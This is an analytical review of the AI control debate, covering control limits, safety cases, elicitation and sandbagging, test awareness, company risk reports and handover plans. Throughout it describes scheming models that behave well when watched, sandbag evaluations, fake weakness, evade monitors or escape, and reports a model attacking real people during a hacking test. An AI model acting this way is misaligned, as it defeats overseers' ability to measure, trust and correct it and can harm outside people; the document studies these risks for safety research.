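Redwood Research estimates that a company building stronger AIs as fast as it can might go from useful models to uncontrollable ones in less than a year. Redwood therefore wants companies to put off uncontrollable models for as long as possible while they use the controllable ones. In his debate with Habryka, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt said that safety-minded people at a company should use whatever influence they have to apply control together with their best attempts at alignment, delay for as long as they can, and put the AIs to work on getting past the stage where control is needed.

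Greenblatt often reasons that researchers helped by powerful AIs will be more capable than today's researchers, so they will be able to do most of the work on that later stage that people could do now. Habryka wanted to put "huge warning flags" around this reasoning, because it can turn into a policy of building very powerful AIs first and deciding afterwards what to do with them. Greenblatt agreed that companies should plan in advance, and that people should already be starting on the tasks they mean to give the AIs.

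The control limit also depends on the company. Shlegeris told Wiblin that he used to think misalignment in AIs able to replace AI researchers was a very hard problem. By 2025 he thought people knew of something like 40 precautions, none especially hard, that would together remove much of the danger, but he had also become much more pessimistic about how many of these precautions companies would find time to take. A model that is controllable at one company might therefore not be controllable at another.

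Greenblatt also fears that a company will underestimate how much vigilance control requires and confuse control with alignment. Unlike an aligned model, one that is merely controlled is safe only as long as people keep watching it. After a year without incidents, staff might take the record as proof that the model is trustworthy and cut back the monitoring, although a scheming model that saw no chance of winning could have produced the same record. Greenblatt says that he and his colleagues chose the word "control" partly because it suggests continued vigilance. He hoped that outside bodies would require companies to keep making the case that their models are safe.

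### Shlegeris and Wentworth

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth argues that scheming by early transformative AI is only a small part of the total danger. He thinks most of the danger comes from later, stronger AI, and from early AI failing to solve the problems that stronger AI will bring. Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but he was not convinced that control should therefore receive less than, say, 20% of all AI safety research effort.

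His reply is more modest than the four-part bet. He wrote that control is not a complete plan and is not presented as one, but that stopping early schemers from escaping or from sabotaging research on a large scale seems good in almost any future. He thought it was up to sceptics to explain why people could ignore that danger. He also rejected a sharp cut-off at human level, arguing that control techniques probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, although he admitted that the phrase is vague.

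Wentworth and Shlegeris are closer on one point than the exchange suggests, since Shlegeris told Wiblin that perhaps most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from AIs smarter than the ones he works on. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had found their real disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

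Wiblin asked whether measures that merely halve the risk are worth having. Shlegeris said yes, giving the example of cutting the chance that an AI takes over the company's data centre from 30% to 15%. He then answered a common objection, that if a company uses a hostile model in enough settings, one of its attacks is bound to succeed. Suppose the company uses the model in 100 settings, and in each one an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being discovered. If the first discovery prevents any further attacks, the overall risk is still 10%, because only the first attack can take place.

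Whether discovery ends the matter is up to the company. If it carries on unchanged after catching the model, the chance that an attack succeeds by the *n*th attempt is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That comes to 19% for two attempts, 47% for six and more than 99.9% for all 100. Shlegeris allows that a company might keep using a model after catching it. He thinks the company could learn enough from the failed attempt to improve its defences, so the odds may change, and that it might have good reason to feel safer the day after catching its AI than the day before. The discovery would surprise him only somewhat, because he already expected to put the chance of misalignment at about 30% by then.

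### Control as a backup

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that control should not replace alignment. He distinguishes two uses for control. Developers could use it to run models that are not aligned well enough, for example to start them on alignment research sooner, or as an extra safeguard in case a model is less aligned than they think.

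Leike finds control compelling as an extra safeguard, because having a weaker, more trusted model watch a stronger one takes few resources and has almost no drawbacks. He doubts that control can justify running a model known to be insufficiently aligned, because researchers do not understand elicitation well enough to be confident in the tests. The attacking team might overlook a strategy or fail to get the model to try its hardest, especially at something like sabotaging research, where success is hard to score. He grants that the team only has to predict what the model could do, which may be easier than getting the model to do it, but he thinks nobody can yet make such predictions well. Control would then add an unknown margin of safety. He recommends building models that people can trust instead of trying to contain dangerous ones.

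Control measures don't have to be as good when they serve as a backup as when they serve as a bridge. Measures that stop only half of all attempts would still halve the risk from a model that is probably aligned, and the company would not need to know exactly how good they were. But they would be a terrible reason to run a model that is probably hostile. Leike can therefore welcome control without believing that anyone can locate the control limit. One reader of his essay agreed that control is a temporary patch, but expected companies to race ahead whether or not they had solved alignment, which would make it vital to get help from early AIs, even imperfectly aligned ones. This is close to Shlegeris's own reason for betting on control.

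When Leike published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. Early in 2025, he had been worried enough about models lying and cheating to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Later that year, fairly simple changes to training greatly improved models' results in tests where one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. These tests are open to Shlegeris's objection that a schemer would pass them too. Leike reported early signs that models can recognise when they are being tested, but his best guess was that this explained little of the improvement.

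He now thinks people do not have to align superintelligence directly, but need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He shares Redwood Research's hope that early AIs will do much of the work, but wants those AIs to be trustworthy before they start. He also wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode", because models were not really superhuman yet and people could still understand what they produced. He said the harder problem of aligning models whose actions people can no longer follow was unsolved.

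Google DeepMind gives control a similar role. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to train an aligned model, and they add monitoring and limits on access in case that fails. The plan covers AI up to roughly the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later research. It does "not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems", which is close to an outright rejection of the omnipotence test as a standard for present planning.

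DeepMind later applied the idea to the AI agents that Google uses internally. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, set out an "AI Control Roadmap" in which alignment is still the primary defence. They compare control to the second set of pedals in a driving instructor's car, where the instructor trusts the learner but can still brake. The safeguards become stricter as models get better at evading detection and doing harm. The team reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most events flagged by its monitoring came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent.

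In its roadmap, DeepMind deliberately assumes the worst about an AI's motives, much as Redwood Research does. DeepMind says current models have not shown the strategic misalignment it plans for, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on safety and alignment, told Fortune that his team borrowed heavily from the methods companies use against malicious employees (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026). He warned that AI is "systematically different from humans", and an agent may act much faster and on a larger scale than any single employee.

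### Gradual revision and the single critical try

DeepMind's plan can leave out arbitrarily capable AI because Shah and colleagues expect AI's abilities to rise without large jumps, as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Developers could then test their safeguards on each new model, find the assumptions that no longer hold, and plan only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AIs will speed up AI research, so the steps might come quickly. They therefore rely on each step being small, however quickly it comes.

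Leike similarly writes that developers can adapt their safeguards "incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood Research employee, goes further. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he left his job in AI safety because he thought existing methods would be enough. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, since no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Progress has been very smooth, he says, and new models need too much capital and improve too slowly during training for that to happen.

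Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that one of these tries is different from the others. People will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", with whatever immature methods they have by then. He does not claim that human science could never solve alignment, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. As an example of immature methods, he points to the history of neural networks. For decades, most researchers built them with a complicated component that worked badly, and a very simple one that worked much better became popular only later. He fears that AI safety will still be at the earlier stage when the first critical try comes.

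MIRI's reply does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says such jumps are a guess and the argument doesn't need them. It points out that the catastrophe in the book's story comes from AIs not far above human level. MIRI's concern is that AIs weak enough to study safely will differ in many important ways from the first ones that are too dangerous for that. People usually muddle through by trial and error, but the book warns that here "early errors wouldn’t leave survivors". A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly says that people can observe their failures and learn from them only up to a certain point, after which a failure kills the observer. Even if AIs cross that point gradually, methods still need to work on both sides of it.

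Suppose a failure is survivable with AIs up to 89 on the scale and fatal from 90. The step from 89 to 90 is no bigger than any other, so measurements of ability at 89 should be a good guide to ability at 90. But a schemer that has every reason to behave well at 89, because it expects to lose, may have every reason to attack at 90. Gradual progress is therefore much better evidence about what the next model can do than about what it will choose to do.

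Carlsmith sees more room for learning. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he notes that people can learn from failures that do not end in disaster, including takeover attempts they catch. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers could practise in safer conditions similar enough to the real thing. The core of the worry, as he sees it, is that nobody can practise this way with AI.

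Control tests are an attempt to practise in that way. The attacking team makes the model at 89 attack as well as it can and checks whether the safety measures hold, instead of waiting for a model to turn hostile at 90. This works as long as researchers can elicit a model's full ability and understand its attacks. Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman, so at some point the tests will stop working. A commenter on *I enjoyed most of IABIED* takes Shlegeris's answer to be that by then earlier AIs, some of them under control, will have sped up alignment research enough for the field to be mature and get the critical try right.

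## How can anyone tell that a model is still too weak?

A control test measures the best attack that a team of researchers can get out of a model. But before running the model, a company needs to know the best attack the model could make for its own purposes. If the model could do much better than the researchers managed, the company is closer to the control limit than it thinks, or already past it.

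### Floors and ceilings

Researchers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because a model can fail a task for reasons other than weakness. The researchers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or overlooked the right approach, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Control needs an upper bound, a level that a hostile model's ability does not exceed.

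Repeating the test helps less than one might hope. Suppose that researchers make a model attack a set of safety measures *n* times, and every attack fails. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success, the highest value of *p* that fits this record at the usual 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which works out at roughly *p* = 3/*n*. After 300 failures in a row, the researchers can be fairly confident that *p* is below 1%. But this covers only attacks like the 300 they tried. A landlord who has watched 300 people fail to pick the lock on the front door knows a lot about the lock and nothing about the windows.

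Even a count of what models have done is usually only a minimum. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. The institute calls the results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may have missed some cases.

### What a model can draw out of itself

Habryka's main objection to control, in his debate with Greenblatt, is about this gap between what testers find and what a model can do. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, he says there is a decent chance that a model will be far better at pursuing its own "most natural objectives" than at anything people can elicit from it. His example is that language models, which learn by guessing the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of writing, are vastly better at this than any person, but he cannot get close to that level of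 skill from them on any other task. He adds that people keep finding new ways to prompt a model that substantially improve its results, which suggests that present methods fall far short of showing the most it could do.

If a hostile model could use that hidden skill to escape, a test of what people can elicit from it would greatly underestimate its ability.

Greenblatt replied that testers do not have to reach everything buried in the model. They only have to do as well as the model itself could when it is trying, which he calls competing with "self-elicitation". If *E* is the ability that testers can draw out and *S* is what the model can draw out of itself, control needs

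*E* ≥ *S*

Suppose the control limit is 80 and the model has a total ability of 95, some of it hidden. If the model can use only 70 of this in an attack, and testers elicit 72, the company can run the model safely even though nobody knows about the rest. If the model can use 90 and testers still elicit 72, the company will think the model is eight points under the limit when it is ten points over.

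The models of the time gave Greenblatt's reply some support. Neither a model that predicts text superbly nor its users can redirect that skill to hacking. Habryka himself guessed that a model of about human level could not elicit its best performance from itself on arbitrary tasks. Testers can also train a model on thousands of practice attacks, while the model has to attack with whatever skill it already has. Still, Greenblatt qualified his point, saying that testers need only match self-elicitation "at least in principle" and that elicitation could go badly wrong with wildly superhuman abilities.

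The inequality can also fail because the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This lowers *E* without changing *S*. Much of the debate was about whether training can overcome sandbagging. Greenblatt argued that researchers can at least measure which training method gets the most out of the model. With 500 test tasks, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 2 percentage points, so they can try many methods and keep the best one. However, this comparison doesn't measure how much more the model could do.

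He also argued that if a model already understands a task, training only has to redirect its aims. He guessed that this takes closer to 32 yes-or-no choices' worth of information than 1,000. Habryka doubted that a little extra training could change how a model thinks, because its original training uses more than 1,000 times as much data. He expected that in the model's place, with hours to think, he would have no trouble sandbagging.

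Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that training would basically work in one hard case, where a scheming model does long tasks and reasons in a form people cannot read, and testers have about 10,000 examples to train it on. The remaining chance of failure, about 30%, is high for a method that is supposed to supply an upper bound on what the model can do.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

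In some industries, a company must argue in advance that its system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The argument is called a safety case, and six British industries use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, asked what one would look like for advanced AI, and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nobody watching it.
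- Control: the AI could not cause a catastrophe with the existing safety measures around it.
- Trustworthiness: the AI could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge that the AI is safe.

An inability argument works only if the model is below *D*, the level at which an AI could cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions. A control argument works only if the model is below the control limit, which good safety measures raise above *D*. Both therefore need an upper bound on the model's ability. A trustworthiness argument does not, and it is the only kind that could satisfy Yudkowsky directly, since an omnipotent AI could do anything. Deference to AI advisers also depends on a trustworthiness argument, because the advisers must themselves be trustworthy.

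To make an inability argument, a team first lists the ways an unrestricted model could cause a disaster. It then designs easier substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plans. Finally, it trains the model on these tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and finds that the model still fails. Clymer and colleagues regard this failure as strong evidence, at least for the strategies in the demonstrations. But the team must also show that the training brings out what the model can do, that the model will not become more capable while in use, and that the team is about as good at thinking up strategies as the model or its users. Clymer and colleagues warn that this last claim may be hard to justify. Someone could later connect the model to software that makes it much more effective, and the testers are unlikely to have found the best such software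 first.

A control argument has the same structure, except that the team attacks with the safety measures in place. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole time a system is in use. By the formula above, the team would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row in testing to support that figure, even if the AI attacked only once while in use.

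Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and perhaps eventually on deference. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) made a similar forecast. It warned that inability arguments, though fairly well established, would stop working as models improved, while the other three kinds had no established methods and had never been tried in practice. The models would probably also be more dangerous by the time developers needed those other arguments.

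Control arguments assume that the test team's strategies are at least as good as any the model would come up with. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that this assumption becomes hard to defend once the model is roughly as capable as a human expert, at least when the danger is that the model manipulates people.

Models may be approaching that point. In May 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, published an assessment of whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set themselves up to run without permission. According to a third-party summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment*, agents scored about 72% on a test of subversion, against about 90% for a human expert. METR concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but could not have made it very robust. This is a somewhat weaker inability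 argument than the kind Clymer and colleagues described, because it depends on the agents failing to sustain an operation they could plausibly start.

### How Anthropic's argument has changed

Anthropic's risk reports, published since 2025, are the fullest record of a company making such arguments. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

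Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about those goals. The claim about deception is still a claim about weakness, so it needs an upper bound on the model's ability to deceive. But Anthropic was relying on the model being too weak to fool the people checking its motives, not too weak to cause a catastrophe.

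Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, assessed the abilities such deception would require, including keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people cannot follow. Anthropic judged the risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It also rated the risk from the next model, Mythos 5, "very low". By September 2026, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low rather than very low", because incidents in tests of hacking ability had made it less certain.

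One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skills a model would need to do harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a misalignment, but "likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were known or appeared only in certain situations.

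Anthropic is relying mainly on a low chance that its models will attempt harm. It is least confident in its safeguards against a thoroughly hostile model, the case control was invented for. So the order that Clymer and colleagues predicted has not quite held. Anthropic seems to have shifted from relying mostly on inability to relying mostly on trustworthiness, without first having a control argument strong enough to be sufficient alone. It uses control as an extra safeguard, as Leike, who works there, recommends.

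Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these might change suddenly as models grow. Outsiders have had limited means of checking. When METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk from models that automate research, it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

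### What the figures for Mythos 5.2 measure

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Control has to guard against covert capabilities, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic judged the model's to be stronger than its predecessors', but not strong enough to undermine the case that the risk is low.

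In an argument from control, good behaviour in tests does not establish that a model is too weak to do harm. A model that stays inside a closed-off test environment may have been unable to leave or may have chosen not to. A falling rate of escapes would therefore strengthen an argument from trustworthiness, but it would not show a limit on what the model can do.

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence if the model thinks it is being tested, and how much weaker depends on how often it suspects a test during ordinary work. Suppose a scheming model attacks only when it does not suspect a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. It would attack in the other 5%. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, it would attack in 10% of them. But if it suspected a test in only 5% of real tasks, it would attack in 95% of them, and the tests would have given its owners very little warning.

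Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. It examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and scored each transcript for test awareness out of 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness appeared to influence a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

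OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how someone is assessing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave best in tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

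A model that misbehaves in a test may also believe that nothing in the test is real. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On this view, bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, much as a success is more informative than a failure in a test of ability.

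Test awareness also makes ability harder to measure. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August report allows that a model might sandbag a test of dangerous abilities because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it hopes to be put to use or to face less monitoring. A low score could therefore come from a weak model, a scrupulous one or a scheming one. Redwood Research chose to test ability because a schemer can fake good motives, but a schemer that recognises the test can fake weakness too. Testing ability still has the advantage that researchers can train a model to try harder, but this again depends on whether Greenblatt or Habryka is right about elicitation.

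The control limit can also fall while a model's general ability stays the same. Since May 2026, UK AISI has tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If so, safety measures that were adequate for last year's model may not contain a new model of equal ability.

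### Where companies draw the line

Google DeepMind once planned to specify the point at which monitoring would stop being enough. In February 2025 its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, had two levels for the reasoning a model would need to work against its overseers. At the lower level, a model could undermine human control if nobody took precautions, and DeepMind proposed automated monitoring as the remedy. At the higher level, automated monitoring would no longer be adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) said it did not expect such monitoring to be sufficient in the long term if models became still better at this reasoning, and that it was looking for other methods.

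Neither level was binding. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind called its levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not tie them to any explicit rule about how much risk to accept.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a single level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches it when it knows enough about its own situation, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that without further precautions DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The framework no longer has a level for the point where monitoring fails. DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches the single level, and may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and the company's defences. It can also accept the risk on grounds of trustworthiness,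 if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

The arguments for the change are that nobody knew how to measure the higher level and that a judgement made when it is needed can use better evidence. But the company no longer has a threshold, set in advance, at which it would have to admit that monitoring was not enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, considers it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability outside the company.

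In its framework, Google DeepMind notes that its tests need to be cautious because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try harder than it does to draw out a model's abilities. There, it can also judge a model by how much the company's own research has sped up. This is close to Greenblatt's reply to Habryka, except that DeepMind compares itself with other groups of people and Greenblatt compares testers with the model.

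A threshold is only useful if a company can tell which side of it a model is on. When Anthropic updated its risk assessment for Mythos 5.2, it listed what had changed since the previous assessment. Mowshowitz liked this format but feared that it would let Anthropic rely on old arguments for too long, because each new model is only a little stronger than the last and the company could dismiss each small change. He tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but asked what results in the biology and hacking tests would have changed Anthropic's mind, and where the threshold would be next time.

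Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI research, which is whether its models double the company's rate of progress. It said that Mythos 5.2 did not. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. That estimate was for a later internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He also cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. A company can say that a model is under the threshold only if the top of the estimated range is under it.

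The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. It added that in the past it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, and that it might do so again.

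## Can AIs weak enough to control do the work that is needed?

METR estimates that AI is already making AI research inside Anthropic nearly twice as fast. This helps the control agenda only if the extra research includes the work needed to make later models safe. How capable an AI must be to do that work depends on what people ultimately want from it, and that capability affects whether they can still control it.

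### Where the bridge could lead

Supporters of control have suggested at least four ways for the bridge to end:

- Controlled AIs help people build AIs that deserve enough trust for a handover, the point at which AIs take over the safety work without control measures.
- Controlled AIs find methods for aligning much stronger AI, including superintelligence, and people apply them.
- Experiments on controlled AIs produce such convincing evidence of danger that companies or governments stop.
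- AIs help people agree on a long halt and enforce it.

Of the work needed from AIs, providing evidence of danger requires the least capability, since a model can do it by misbehaving in an experiment. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that few people now believe in the risks of racing to superintelligence, and that evidence from AIs somewhat below that level could make people much more cautious. Control would help a little by letting researchers run more of these experiments. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), also values such evidence. If neither people nor early AIs are capable enough to make superintelligence safe, research that shows this would give people a reason to change course.

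A halt requires more of AIs, but much of the work is engineering that people can test. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is one of its authors, according to Tremlett's forum thread *AI 2040* (2026). He and Thomas Larsen, a co-author, also drafted a rough roadmap for a company that cannot count on governments to slow everyone down. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises it. They suggest using AI labour to gain time, for example by having AIs design AI inspectors that monitor an international agreement and report only whether its members are complying.

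When time is short, Greenblatt favours a handover.

### What a handover requires

In a full handover, people give AIs nearly all the work of developing safe successors, dealing with outside dangers such as a rival company's AI, and deciding on strategy. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* why control can't do much to protect people at this stage. The AIs would do crucial work that is extremely hard to check, such as setting the whole strategy for managing AI risk, so a hostile AI could do great harm just by giving bad advice.

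The AIs therefore need good judgement on confusing questions as well as good intentions. Greenblatt wants the result to be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. He thinks judgement comparable to Rohin Shah's or Nate Soares's would probably be good enough, although people like these disagree enormously about AI risk.

These AIs wouldn't have to be perfect, because each generation would work on making the next one more trustworthy. Greenblatt calls the condition in which this succeeds a "Basin of Good Deference". For example, if each generation had 0.8 times as many serious faults as the one before, about a tenth of the faults would remain after ten generations. If the factor were 1.2, there would be about six times as many as at the start. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but not that it is easy to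 get into. Given a good start, he guesses that the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, even if the company is only about a month ahead of its competitors.

He would hand over only to AIs that are slightly more capable than necessary, because stronger ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. AIs no smarter than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast. A smarter AI that worked 500 times as fast instead of 20 times would save little time overall, because people would already have spent months making the handover safe.

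Let *H* be the lowest level of ability at which AIs could take over the safety work if they were trustworthy. In the roadmap, the company raises its models to *H*, pauses there, and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy. This goes best if *H* is below the control limit *L*. If *H* is 85 and *L* is 90, the models stay under control throughout. If *H* is 95 instead, the company has to get from 90 to 95 with models it can't control and can't yet trust. Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some of that risk to have more time at *H* to prepare the handover.

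Their roadmap assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, and they still consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

### A lower target than aligned superintelligence

Wentworth says that control rests on the hope that early transformative AI can solve the hard technical problems of superintelligence. One commenter on his essay thinks it is enough to build successors at least as trustworthy as people, and that this is notably easier. People can compare a human-level AI's work with that of human experts, whereas a method for aligning superintelligence has to work on something nobody has built. Trustworthy AIs could also advise people to delay building superintelligence, or not to build it.

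Carlsmith gives a more careful argument for aiming lower. He considers an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following Leike, he calls it an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too. But they may be able to build only the MVP unaided, and then use its help to reach superintelligence safely. He adds that everyone already assumes AI capabilities will advance this way, since nobody imagines humans building superintelligence directly.

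An alignment MVP doesn't require a handover. People could go on supervising the research, perhaps stepping in only when they see a problem.

The lower target postpones the problem of superintelligence and leaves most of it to AIs that are faster and more numerous than human researchers. Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay agreed that this makes the plan much better but was still nervous about it. The routes most likely to justify dropping control seemed to have the most open research questions. If so, the controlled AIs would have to do original research before anyone could trust their successors.

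### Slop without scheming

Wentworth expects early AIs to fail at this research in a way that control does not address. In what *The Case Against AI Control Research* calls the median path to disaster, a company builds early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks it for a way to align superintelligence. Without intending to deceive, the AI produces slop, meaning work that looks good on inspection but is wrong or useless. The team has only worked on weaker models and can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, so it accepts the answer. The company goes ahead, and people notice the mistake too late or never.

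This can happen even if every control measure works. In one of Wentworth's variations, somebody examines the AI and concludes that it is not scheming, but its answers may still be wrong. In another, the team asks the AI to criticise its own proposal or prove that it will work. The AI produces arguments with subtle but fatal loopholes, because finding an argument that sounds good to these researchers is much easier than solving the problem. Adding more generations of AI between the first and superintelligence doesn't help either, because each would have to get the next to solve the problems of the one after that, and slop could enter at any step.

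Wentworth has heard many researchers put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% to 20% because they think early transformative AI is that likely to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for early scheming but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

One critic objected that several of his variations are failures of leadership, such as a company that never asks its alignment team for help, and that the others would ruin any kind of safety research. The critic asked why control should be singled out. Someone replied in the thread that technical understanding helps with leadership too. In a well-understood field like electrical engineering, it is far easier for managers to coordinate, for officials to write rules, and for mediocre researchers to avoid fooling themselves. The same person conceded that other areas of safety research share this weakness to some extent.

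Shlegeris, who defends control as one worthwhile precaution among several, doesn't deny that slop is a problem. He thinks control includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs, though Redwood Research had mostly studied how to stop them from causing a sudden catastrophe. Others in the thread worry that a scheming AI would be more inclined to hold back its best work when asked to make AI safer than when asked to make it more capable. If so, control would help safety research in particular.

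Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree mainly about early scheming, and Wentworth has mentioned several reasons it might not matter much. The critical AIs may arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Reading a model's written reasoning may still be enough to catch scheming. Models may not scheme by default, or may fail to cooperate with one another. Wentworth is adding up the probabilities of these possibilities, so none has to be very likely by itself. He also pointed out that if slop and scheming both stayed at roughly their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AIs for alignment.

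An exchange about checking an AI's answers shows how the two problems differ. A defender of control, apparently Shlegeris, imagined asking an AI a numerical question that would take a person eight hours to answer. To catch a lie, he would ask for the reasoning, rephrase the question and ask again. He thought even von Neumann would have trouble inventing consistent wrong answers. His opponent objected that a capable AI would make a subtle mistake that comes naturally to anyone thinking about the question, or repeat an error that most human experts believe, and could do either consistently. An honest AI trained on those experts' approval might give the same wrong answer. The defender replied that he expected researchers to be able to solve most of this problem, and his opponent said only that it would take more than rephrasing.

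### Two stages of risk

Another commenter put invented numbers on Wentworth's two stages, with a 10% risk of catastrophe from early AI and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then

(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.99) = 0.9%

In this example, spending a billion dollars on control halves the early risk, which raises the chance of survival from 0.9% to 0.95% (0.95 × 0.01). Spending the same money on aligning superintelligence cuts the later risk from 99% to 98%, which raises the chance of survival from 0.9% to 1.8% (0.90 × 0.02).

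The commenter took this as a reply to Wentworth, because even the smaller gain would easily be worth a billion dollars if humanity's survival depends on it. That is a good reason to fund control if there is money for both. But if researchers have to choose, the example supports Wentworth, since the gain from alignment is 18 times as large.

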